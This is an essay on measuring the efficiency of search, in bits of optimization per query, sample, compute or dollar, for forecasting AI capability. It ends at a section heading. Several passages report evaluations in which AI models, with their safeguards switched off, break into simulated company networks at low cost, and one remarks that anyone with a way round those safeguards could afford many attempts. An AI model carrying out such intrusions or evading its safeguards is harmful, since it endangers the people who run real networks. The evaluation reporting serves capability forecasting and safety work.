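# Measuring search power per query, sample and unit of compute, and using it to forecast AI capability

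## What a search spends and what it achieves

In computer science, a search is any process that looks through a set of possibilities for one that meets some standard. A chess program searches among legal moves, a chemist searches among molecules, and a programmer searches among possible changes to code. The efficiency of a search is how much it achieves for the resources it uses. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have a practical reason to measure this efficiency, because AI systems now carry out long searches without human help and some of what they can find is dangerous.

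Most of the vocabulary comes from optimization theory. Each possibility is a candidate, the objective function is the rule that scores candidates, and a query, or function evaluation, is one use of that rule to score one candidate. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the case in which the searcher can learn about the problem only through queries. The searcher draws a candidate from a probability distribution, learns its score, revises the distribution based on that score and draws again, until it first evaluates a candidate with the best possible score. The objective function is called a "black box" in this case because the searcher sees the scores but not how they are produced. In a white-box problem, the searcher can read the problem's own data, as a route planner reads a map. Much of what AI systems do falls between the two. For example,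 a model looking for a bug in a program can often both run the program and read its code.

The scores come from a verifier, which is whatever the searcher uses to check whether a candidate works, such as a test, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment. The verifier applies the abstract rule set by the objective function, sometimes badly. For example, a program can pass every test its developers wrote and still be wrong. Verifiers also differ enormously in speed, because a computer can check many proofs in seconds while an experiment on living cells may take weeks.

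Searches that use AI models can also be measured in samples. A language model can attempt the same problem many times and produce something different each time. Each candidate or complete attempt is a sample, whether or not anything evaluates it. The number of samples can differ from the number of queries. If a model writes a hundred proofs and a checker examines only one, the search has used a hundred samples and one query. A single long attempt at a programming task is one sample, but it may include dozens of test runs, each of which is a query.

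### A hidden string of 20 positions

A small puzzle illustrates most of the difficulties. Someone picks a string of 20 zeros and ones at random and hides it, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely candidates. The searcher submits complete strings, one at a time, and the verifier responds to each. The searcher may record every query and response, and may calculate for as long as it likes between queries. The puzzle ends when the searcher submits the hidden string, so a searcher that has already worked out the answer must still make one last query.

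The puzzle has two versions, which differ only in the verifier's response. In the right-or-wrong version, the verifier returns "right" for the hidden string and "wrong" for the other 1,048,575 strings. In the match-count version, it returns the number of positions where the submitted string matches the hidden one, but not which positions they are. For example, if the strings had five positions instead of 20, a guess of 10011 for the hidden string 10110 would return 3.

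Both versions are standard benchmarks, called Needle (as in a haystack) and OneMax, and Doerr discusses both. The match-count version is also a simplified form of the board game Mastermind, as *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) points out. The code has two colours, and the only answer pegs are the black ones, which count correct positions.

The random choice of string matters because, for any fixed string, there is a trivial searcher that submits that string first and finishes in one query. A problem becomes interesting only when the searcher has to handle a class of possible hidden strings.

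### The result without the effort

Finding the hidden string is the same achievement in either version. This achievement is usually measured in bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. Twenty halvings take 1,048,576 candidates down to one, so the hidden string is a 20-bit result. In general, the number of bits of optimization is the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the chance that a baseline process, such as random guessing, would have done at least as well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this measure in a blog post, *Optimization* (2008), where he describes 20 bits as enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

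That figure doesn't measure effort. A searcher that works through all the strings in order is certain to succeed, and it gets the same 20 bits as one that succeeds in a fraction of the tries. A reader commented on the post that if nobody counts the evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he described intelligence as efficient optimization. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which resources to count and how to add them together, which he did not settle.

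AI forecasters follow compute more closely than any other resource. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute goes into building a model, and inference compute goes into each use of the finished model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages of training: pretraining, which produces a raw model whose skill at compressing text researchers can measure, and reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

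Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), using the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Its programmers had to build it only once, but it had to search anew in every game. If training a system takes T operations and each use takes I, then n uses require an average of T/n + I operations each. With only one use, that average includes all of T. Over a billion uses, the training share may be negligible, leaving an average close to I. T therefore affects who can build such a system, while I affects who can run it and how often.

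### What a forecaster learns from the price

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two Astra models had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

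The cost of a success affects what it implies about the following year. The break-in cost $168, so anyone with access to the model and a way round its safeguards could afford many attempts. If it had cost $50 million, few organisations could repeat it, and the forecaster's main question would be how fast the cost was likely to fall. A searcher that solves a problem cheaply might also solve a harder one on a hundred times the budget, even without a better model, although whether extra spending helps has to be measured case by case.

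The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related worry about one of the most widely used trends in AI forecasting. The research organisation METR charts the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. That length has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord points out that spending has grown too, with the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) generated per task rising about 100,000-fold over seven years. AI labour becomes no more expensive relative to human labour as long as the cost of a task rises no faster than its length. If the cost rises faster, higher spending accounts for part of the trend, and the chart shows what AI can do some time before anyone would want to pay for it.

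Ord found what he called moderate evidence for the second case. That evidence is a single METR chart of a small selection of models, some with estimated prices, so it is weak support for a claim about the whole field. His question remains relevant whatever the data show, because it can't be answered from a trend in results without a matching record of costs.

### Dangerous search capability

A search capability is dangerous when the rare thing it finds could do serious harm. Software flaws are the clearest current example. A large program can behave in more ways than anyone could list, and a tiny share of those behaviors may let an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent. The searcher has a good verifier, because testing a suspected flaw on a copy of the program can often show whether it is real. Defenders can run the same search and fix what they find.

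The difficulty of the task, the budget and the success rate describe such a capability well enough for forecasting, without an account of technique. AISI's results on The Last Ones, an earlier and weaker simulated network, include all three. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the task, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The budget was 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

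Official thresholds tend to be less complete. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model has "Critical" capability if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The definition specifies the difficulty of the task but not the budget or the success rate, so a model that met it for $200 would receive the same label as one that needed $20 million.

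A success rate means little unless we know how difficult the tasks are. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, using challenges in four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy grade rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard grade from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade.

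### Five ways to count the effort

Any ratio of result to effort needs a denominator. Five are in common use, and each can disagree with the rest:

- Queries count only the demands on the verifier, so a searcher can look thrifty while it does a vast amount of calculation between them.
- Samples count attempts of any size, and one sample may be a single guess or several days of work.
- Operations count the calculation and miss whatever the verifier costs in laboratory time, materials or human attention.
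- Money takes in everything that somebody charges for, and it moves with prices and discounts even when the search itself stays the same.
- Elapsed time shrinks when many machines work side by side, though the total work may not shrink at all.

Theorists usually measure a search by its number of queries, because they can prove limits on that number. They explicitly leave out other work: in query complexity, as *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* (2018) puts it, "All other computation is free." Sending many queries at once saves time, but the search cannot use the first answer to improve the second query, and Doerr notes that it can need many more queries in total.

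Operation counts predict running time poorly, although they look like the most physical of the five measures. One reason, according to *The Framework Tax* (2023), is that some operations can run in parallel much more than others, and a simple total doesn't reflect this. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) gives examples in which the ranking of two models reverses when the measure changes, and warns that researchers can mislead readers, perhaps unknowingly, by publishing only the measure that favours their own model.

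The same reversal probably appears in AISI's figures for money and tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, a factor of about 71. AISI also compared the two on tasks that both solved every time, so the average cost of an attempt equals the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded). On those tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28, a factor of about 45. The gap is narrower most likely because V4-Pro used more tokens on each task. If so, Opus 4.5 was more efficient per token, even though V4-Pro was far more efficient per dollar.

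## Counting the result of a search in bits

Finding the hidden string scores 20 bits. Most searches end less neatly, with something good that isn't the best possible, and Yudkowsky's measure covers those too. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the search. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* has three steps:

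1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the search achieved. If every outcome is equally likely, this is simply their share of the total.
3. Take the reciprocal of that sum, then its base-two logarithm.

Suppose a searcher in the match-count version of the puzzle stops at a string that matches the hidden one in 18 of its 20 positions. One string matches in all 20 positions, 20 strings match in exactly 19, and 190 match in exactly 18, so 211 strings are at least as good. That is about one in 4,970 of all possible strings, so the searcher has achieved 12.3 bits, the base-two logarithm of 4,970. Getting the last two positions right would add another 7.7. A string with ten matches, the average for a random guess, scores only 0.8 bits.

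In the right-or-wrong version, the same 18-match string scores zero bits. All the wrong strings tie for last, so every string is at least as good as this one.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and makes scores from unrelated tasks additive. For example, a one-in-eight result on one task (3 bits) and a one-in-four result on another (2 bits) make a one-in-32 result for the pair (5 bits).

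The ranking has to be fixed before the result is known. Every sequence of 30 coin flips has a one in 2^30 chance of occurring, so anyone who chose the goal after seeing the flips could credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer was to believe in a supposed goal only if it helps predict what happens next. A search with a verifier mostly avoids the problem, because the verifier sets the ranking in advance.

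Yudkowsky also read the score as a measure of surprise, and concluded that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on the post showed that this doesn't always follow. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

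### How the baseline decides the score

A short computer program that passes all its tests can be scored against two baselines, here using invented probabilities. The first baseline is characters typed at random. If one random string in 2^900 would pass the tests, the program scores 900 bits. The second baseline is the output of a language model that has read a description of the task. If one in 50 of its samples passes, the same program scores 5.6 bits. If next year's model passes with half its samples, the score drops to one bit.

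The program is the same each time. The baseline now accounts for the other 894 bits, because training has made the model far more likely than random typing to produce a working program. The 900-bit figure measures how rare working programs are among strings of characters, while the 5.6-bit figure measures how much searching is left for someone who has the model. A forecaster usually needs the smaller figure, which researchers can also measure directly by drawing samples and counting successes. However, it is a poor long-term measure, because the score for the same achievement falls whenever the models improve.

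Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in people. A solution that comes to mind without effort seems probable, so people give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. Machines still couldn't match what humans found obvious, and progress below that level didn't seem to count.

Outside software, it can be hard to say what "without the search" means. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair asks whether we should imagine that the optimizer is gone or that it is present but inactive, and what inactivity would mean for something like evolution. One commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. Another objected that noise can be worse than no output, because a car with random controls hits things while a car with no driver stays where it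 is. With noise as the baseline, a driver would therefore be credited with bits of optimization just for parking. Altair's later *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) compares a system with its own default behaviour, averaged over a range of starting conditions.

Even a baseline that seems natural may require ignoring something we know. Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. If he imagines the friend turning at random at each junction, their arrival seems very unlikely. The essay "Meaning and Agency" (quoted in a comment under *Optimisation Measures*, 2023) points out that the passenger doesn't believe the turns are random, since he knows the friend is heading for the airport. To build the baseline, he has to ignore the friend's purpose and keep everything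 else he knows. Evaluators of AI models have an easier job because they can name a particular model, prompt and settings as the baseline, and a score in bits means little unless they do.

### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky ended *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" rules out specialists such as Deep Blue, which could optimize only chess positions. The term can't cover every conceivable problem, since no searcher is best on all of them. "Efficient" refers to his proposal to divide optimization power by the resources used. *Optimization* also suggests another way to account for resources, which is to estimate how much earlier design work it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

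He wanted some correction like this so that evolution wouldn't look as intelligent as a human engineer. Evolution has produced things no engineer can build, but it had billions of years and an enormous number of experiments to do it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed a production function instead, which describes how output on a particular task changes with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded much of this, calling his own division "very naive" and "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. The ratio misleads because bits are logarithms. An 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than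 a 40-bit one, but doubling the number of random guesses adds only about one bit.

Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering. If two systems use the same resources, the one with the better result ranks higher. If one system uses more and also achieves more, it may be impossible to rank them. He doubted that production functions would solve this problem, because they need common units for very different inputs and outputs. Market prices provide such units, but people in the market still have to work out what everything is worth.

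Hanson's version is still closer to what a forecaster needs. It describes a curve with a result for every budget, which Yudkowsky's ratio reduces to a single point. A system that does poorly on a small budget may gain the most from a large one, and the ratio wouldn't show that.

### Tries, speed and wealth

The score in bits leaves out the number of tries. In the discussion under his post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that the score reflects the resources a search needs indirectly, because it depends on what a system actually achieves. An AI with one year to deliver will score zero if its exhaustive search needs a century. His critic largely accepted this but noted that the same search would get different scores if run for ten minutes and for ten years, so the time limit must be specified. Armstrong agreed that the score belongs to a whole system, including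 its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. This works for tests with a fixed budget, such as AISI's 100 million tokens per attempt, but it doesn't help to compare two systems that both succeed within the limit using very different amounts of resources.

Another commenter in that discussion compared two puzzles. One is to find the number that makes a required total when added to a known number, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula comes out as required, and nobody then knew a method that was fast for every formula. A random guess can have the same odds of solving either puzzle, in which case a basic calculator that does the subtraction gets as many bits as a program that can solve any such formula. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) similarly complains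 that the discussion of optimization power never mentions computational complexity, the theory of how much work different problems require. It also says the measure doesn't help identify the pace of AI development.

One possible fix is to count bits per second. Richard Kennaway raised this idea in a comment under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of the original essay, but objected that the rate would be proportional to clock speed, and a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster. Counting bits per operation avoids this problem, since a faster chip does the same operations in less time. But seconds still matter to anyone worried about attacks, because defenders need time to respond.

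Hanson also asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which lets people achieve improbable things too. A billionaire who wants to live on a particular cliff will probably end up there, even if they are bad at searching. One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since anyone who buys a phone is paying for the work of its engineers. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain. His full definition divides optimization power by the resources used, including money.

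The raw number of bits may be the right measure for some questions about danger. Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization* that an AI able to wipe out humanity is no less deadly because someone denies that it is "really intelligent". It would also be just as deadly if it succeeded through vast resources rather than a clever method.

### Large spaces and small improvements

The score also grows with the size of the space, even when the extra possibilities make a problem no harder. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby compared two tasks. The first is to output 10 million identical bits. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output 10 million bits that form a pleasant song when played as an audio file. This is much harder, but success scores lower because far more outputs qualify. Asking for 20 million bits in the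 first task would roughly double its score, though a one-line program would still solve it.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. The task would be the harder of the two for a searcher that guesses at random and is told only whether each guess is "good" or "bad". He suggested accounting for the difference by asking how hard it is to find a program that solves the task. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it implies that the score doesn't measure difficulty for a searcher that can reason about the problem, as current AI models can.

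The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong pointed out that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case the AI is nothing to fear. Some readers thought it was right to keep difficulty and value separate, because the value of moving up the ranking depends on the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99 and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

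That reply is persuasive if the score is meant to measure only how rare a result is. It works less well for comparing systems. Altair's post shows that two systems can reach equally valuable outcomes and get equal scores even if only one had missed far better outcomes that were open to it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) adds that ranks can't be summed over time in any natural way, because they can only be used to pick out a particular position, such as the best or worst moment.

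### Measures based on utility

A measure that reflects the size of an improvement needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes the scale but not the preferences, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. A good measure should therefore give the same answer on any of these scales. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by mattmacdermott, reviews several attempts at such a measure and finds a problem with each.

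An example adapted from its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, shows that Yudkowsky's measure can give a higher average score to an agent that does worse on average. Three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and are worth 0, 3 and 4. Ann always gets the 3. Bob gets the 4 half the time and the 0 the other half. Ann averages 3 and Bob averages 2, below the baseline average of 2.33. Yet on Yudkowsky's measure Ann scores 0.58 bits and Bob averages 0.79.

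One repair replaces shares of probability with shares of utility. It measures each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome, then calculates how much of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result doesn't depend on the scale, but Bob still wins, by 0.40 bits to zero. The score also depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if it can never happen. Adding an impossible catastrophe worth minus a million raises Bob's score for reaching the 4 from 0.81 bits to 1.58. Such an addition moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original score, and so removes the information about utility that the repair was meant to add. Both posts state incorrectly that it can make the score arbitrarily low.

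John Wentworth's approach turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average length of the outcome's description, in a code designed for that distribution. This puts Ann ahead of Bob by one bit, so it does reflect how much better her results are. But that bit is just her one-unit lead in average utility, and doubling all the utilities would make it two bits.

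Altair's proposal, as *Optimisation Measures* adapts it, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. Ann scores 0.29. Doubling every utility leaves her score unchanged, but adding 10 to every utility lowers it to 0.05. The method therefore needs a natural zero for utility, and Altair suggested that having no resources might provide one.

### What a perfect measure would have to be

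*Optimisation Measures* then asks whether any measure could avoid all these faults. It sets out seven requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding the same number to every utility.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
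- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score for a gamble between two results is the average of their separate scores.
- The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The post proves that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it is expected utility rescaled so that the baseline scores zero. Under the averaging rule, the overall score must be an average of the scores for individual outcomes. Because higher expected utility always means a higher score, those individual scores must rank all gambles as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in scale and zero point. One measure that qualifies is the gain in expected utility divided by the utility gap between two fixed outcomes. It is easy to calculate, but it is not interesting because it adds nothing to expected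 utility.

This is weaker than an impossibility proof, because "interesting" has no formal definition. A cleverly chosen scale might still be useful, and the post calls its result only "moderately strong evidence" against that. One reader also questioned whether the score should follow expected utility at all, since robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than finding a menial job, even if the job pays more. The reply was that we might want to give credit only for useful optimization. A forecaster of dangerous capabilities has reason to agree with the reader, because the forecaster wants to know what a system could find, whether or not its current user would benefit.

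Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post also presents, drops the averaging rule. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, to measure how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline. The score is the smallest shift that could have raised expected utility as much as the action did, so any shift beyond that minimum adds nothing. A matching rule gives negative scores when expected utility falls. Ann gets 0.14 bits and Bob gets minus 0.02, which puts them in the right order on any utility scale.

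Garrabrant's formula works badly for rare targets, though. A searcher that finds the hidden string in the right-or-wrong puzzle half the time scores almost exactly one bit, whether the string has 20 positions or 40. A searcher that is certain to succeed scores infinity. The size of the space no longer inflates the score, but only because the formula measures reliability and is barely affected by how rare the target is. That makes it a poor choice for forecasting searches for rare and dangerous things.

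In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system's choices instead of its results. The score is how much better we can predict those choices by assuming the system pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time, which scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score one bit, and so would one that always ran away, since its choices are just as predictable. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, but the maximum score still grows with the number of decisions and the options at each.

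None of these alternatives includes the resources the search uses. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, make them central to their measure of biological intelligence. They divide the resources a random walk through the possibilities would use by the resources the organism's search uses, and take the base-ten logarithm. A score of 3 means the organism used a thousandth of what the random walk would have. An organism can't score highly on this measure by trying everything, but researchers have to know what the random walk would have used to calculate the score.

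## What blind guessing achieves

A score in bits leaves out the number of tries, so a high score may come from a good search method or just from many tries. To tell which, we need to know how many bits blind search would get with the same number of tries. A blind searcher draws candidates from the baseline distribution, learns nothing from their scores along the way, and keeps the best one. If it evaluates every candidate once, the number of samples equals the number of queries.

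Suppose a blind searcher draws N candidates and then one more, with no ties. All N + 1 candidates come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the last one beats the others with probability 1/(N + 1). This is the average chance that one baseline draw does at least as well as the best of N, and the score in bits depends on that chance. The base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is very close to log2 N. A thousand guesses therefore score about 10 bits, a million score about 20, and each doubling of the number of guesses adds about one bit.

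In the match-count version of the hidden-string puzzle, the best of 1,000 random strings most often has 17 of the 20 positions right. One string in 776 does at least that well, so the result scores 9.6 bits. Getting at least 18 positions right takes about 5,000 guesses on average, at least 19 takes about 50,000, and all 20 takes about a million.

These figures describe typical results, and near certainty takes more evaluations. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes a calculation by the computer scientist Thomas English that 916 evaluations are enough to find, with 99.99% certainty, a candidate better than 99% of all the others, whatever the size of the space. A place in the top 1% is worth only 6.6 bits, although log2 916 is 9.8.

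Blind search can look impressive on small problems. *Quantum Interference as a Proposal Mechanism for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers 10,000 random draws, which give about 13.3 bits. That is 89% of the bits needed to reach the best solution on a problem with 15 yes-or-no choices, but only 46% on one with 29. An algorithm that does well on small test problems may therefore owe much of its success to chance.

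### Three figures for a thousand samples

Researchers use three formulas for the best of N samples. For N = 1,000 they give 9.97, 10.8 and 8.5 bits.

The first is log2 N, from the argument above. It averages the chance of doing as well, then converts that average to bits. The second formula converts each result to bits before averaging, which gives a higher figure because very lucky results have very high scores. The derivation uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). In nats, the score of a single random draw follows the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment and lasts one unit of time on average. The best of N draws corresponds to the last of N bulbs to fail. With N bulbs lit, the first failure comes after an average of 1/N. The next takes another 1/(N − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which adds 1. The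 total is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 1,000 samples it is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits.

The third figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results of best-of-N selection and the baseline. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio of an outcome's probability under selection to its baseline probability as N × F^(N−1), where F is the baseline chance of an outcome that ranks no higher. Selection makes the very best outcomes about N times as likely, because their F is close to 1, but the ratio falls quickly further down the ranking. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the results that selection produces. It would be ln N if every result came from the very top, but lower-ranked results reduce it to ln N − (N − 1)/N. For 1,000 samples, this is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits.

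| Samples (N) | log2 N | Expected bits of the best sample | Divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.5 |

The formulas differ most clearly in the row for a single sample. One random draw scores 1.4 bits on average because it is sometimes good by luck. Its divergence is zero because no selection has changed the probabilities. For large N, all three figures rise by one bit with each doubling, so the gaps between them stay fixed. Expected bits is the right comparison for the average score of a real search, while the divergence measures how far selection has changed the probabilities.

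When AI developers have a model write N answers and keep the one that a reward function scores highest, they take a small divergence as a sign that the method has preserved the original model's abilities. Many papers treat ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit, whereas the formula gives 8.5 bits for 1,000 samples and grows without limit.

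The derivation assumed that outcomes form a smooth ranking, but here there are only two outcomes. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely outcome is far below 1, which makes a repeat among the samples unlikely. This condition usually holds for a model writing long essays but never for one answering yes or no.

Ties have an even larger effect in the right-or-wrong version of the puzzle. After 1,000 blind guesses, the searcher has about one chance in 1,049 of holding the hidden string, and otherwise it holds a wrong one. Its expected score is 0.02 bits and the divergence is 0.008. A thousand guesses yield ten bits of result only if the verifier can rank the wrong strings. When it can't, log2 N still measures how much the guesses have multiplied the chance of success.

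### Active information

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), the philosopher William Dembski and the electrical engineer Robert Marks define three measures using the probability p that a blind search succeeds and the probability q that a search with some knowledge of the problem succeeds. The endogenous information, log2(1/p), is the difficulty of the problem for blind search. The exogenous information, log2(1/q), is the difficulty that remains when the search uses that knowledge. The active information, log2(q/p), is the difference between the two and measures how much the knowledge helped.

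Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. The lock has 100,000 combinations, so a searcher who makes eight different guesses has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. The endogenous information is therefore 13.6 bits. If the searcher knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain. The chance rises to 8 in 3,125, and the exogenous information is 8.61 bits. The active information is 5.00 bits, one for each wheel, because knowing that a digit is even halves the possibilities on that wheel.

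False beliefs can make active information negative. A searcher who wrongly believes that every digit is odd will never open the lock. Dembski and Marks also mention *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E. Anyone reconstructing a passage from it would do worse by assuming that E is as common as in ordinary English.

The paper also counts extra guesses as a source of active information. If one guess succeeds with probability p, then Q independent guesses succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^Q, which is about pQ when pQ is small. Q blind queries therefore supply about log2 Q bits, regardless of the size of the space. Running 1,024 machines in parallel adds only 10 bits.

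The paper therefore uses two baselines. In the lock example, the blind searcher also gets eight guesses, so the 5 bits measure only knowledge. Measured against a single blind guess, the same search would have 8 bits of active information, of which 3 come from making eight guesses. A figure for active information is hard to interpret unless its source states how many guesses the baseline was allowed.

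### The argument for intelligent design

Dembski and Marks used these measures to argue for intelligent design (ID), the view that an intelligent designer shaped living things. One of their targets was a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution. It starts with random letters, repeatedly copies them with errors and keeps the copy closest to the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". They argued that such programs succeed because the programmer has supplied active information, and that it is wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information. Dembski (2009) called this "an argument that supports ID" in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*.

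The definitions don't support that conclusion. Active information compares two probabilities but doesn't show why one is higher. In the lock example, it would be 5 bits whether the owner had told the searcher about the even digits or the searcher had noticed wear on the wheels. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, objected that the measures are only logarithms of probabilities under a new name. The name matters to the argument because people expect "information", unlike a high probability, to have come from someone. Tellgren also questioned what Dembski and Marks assume a searcher knows. They assume it knows the target's size, but consider it unwarranted to assume it knows that similar candidates have similar scores.

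In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, the geneticist Joe Felsenstein (2009) accepted the arithmetic but concluded that natural selection would still work. He reports that random typing would need about 10^40 tries to produce the phrase and one version of Dawkins's program needs about 728, which gives 124 bits of active information. In nature, the corresponding information would lie in how fitness varies between similar genotypes, and natural selection would transfer it into organisms. Fitness may vary smoothly for ordinary physical reasons, since most things affect each other only weakly. He gives the example that moving a pebble in a garden doesn't rearrange the trees.

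The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse similarly wrote in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (2022) that the argument, when applied to biology, amounts only to the claim that nature has to be a certain way for evolution to work. Elsberry (2009), in *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers*, objected that even a successful argument against evolution would be evidence for design only if there were no third possibility. Dembski has continued to defend the idea, and his *Nature's Missing Law of Information* presents a 2025 monograph that calls it a law of nature. A forecaster can use the measures without taking a position on this dispute, because forecasting depends on how much a searcher's knowledge helps, wherever it came from.

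### Why bits per query misleads

Dembski and Marks also divide the endogenous information by the number of queries a successful search needs, which gives an average in bits per query. In one of their examples, a simple searcher for the match-count puzzle changes one randomly chosen position at a time and keeps the change if the count improves. Starting with all 20 positions wrong, it needs 72 changes on average, so it averages 20/72 ≈ 0.28 bits per query.

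Average bits per query works for comparing two searchers that solve the same problem, because it ranks them by the number of queries they need. It fails when budgets or results differ. Blind search gains about 10 bits after 1,024 queries, or 0.01 per query, and 20 bits after a million, or 0.00002 per query. Its efficiency appears to fall about 500-fold, even though each new guess is as likely to hit the target as the first.

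Dividing bits by queries makes short searches look better than long ones. Suppose a system uses 1,000 queries to find a 15-bit result, and a blind searcher makes ten guesses and gets 3.3 bits. The blind searcher gets 0.33 bits per query and the system gets 0.015, so blind guessing appears 22 times as efficient. But a blind searcher would need about 33,000 guesses to match what the system found in 1,000 queries.

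### Bits beyond blind search

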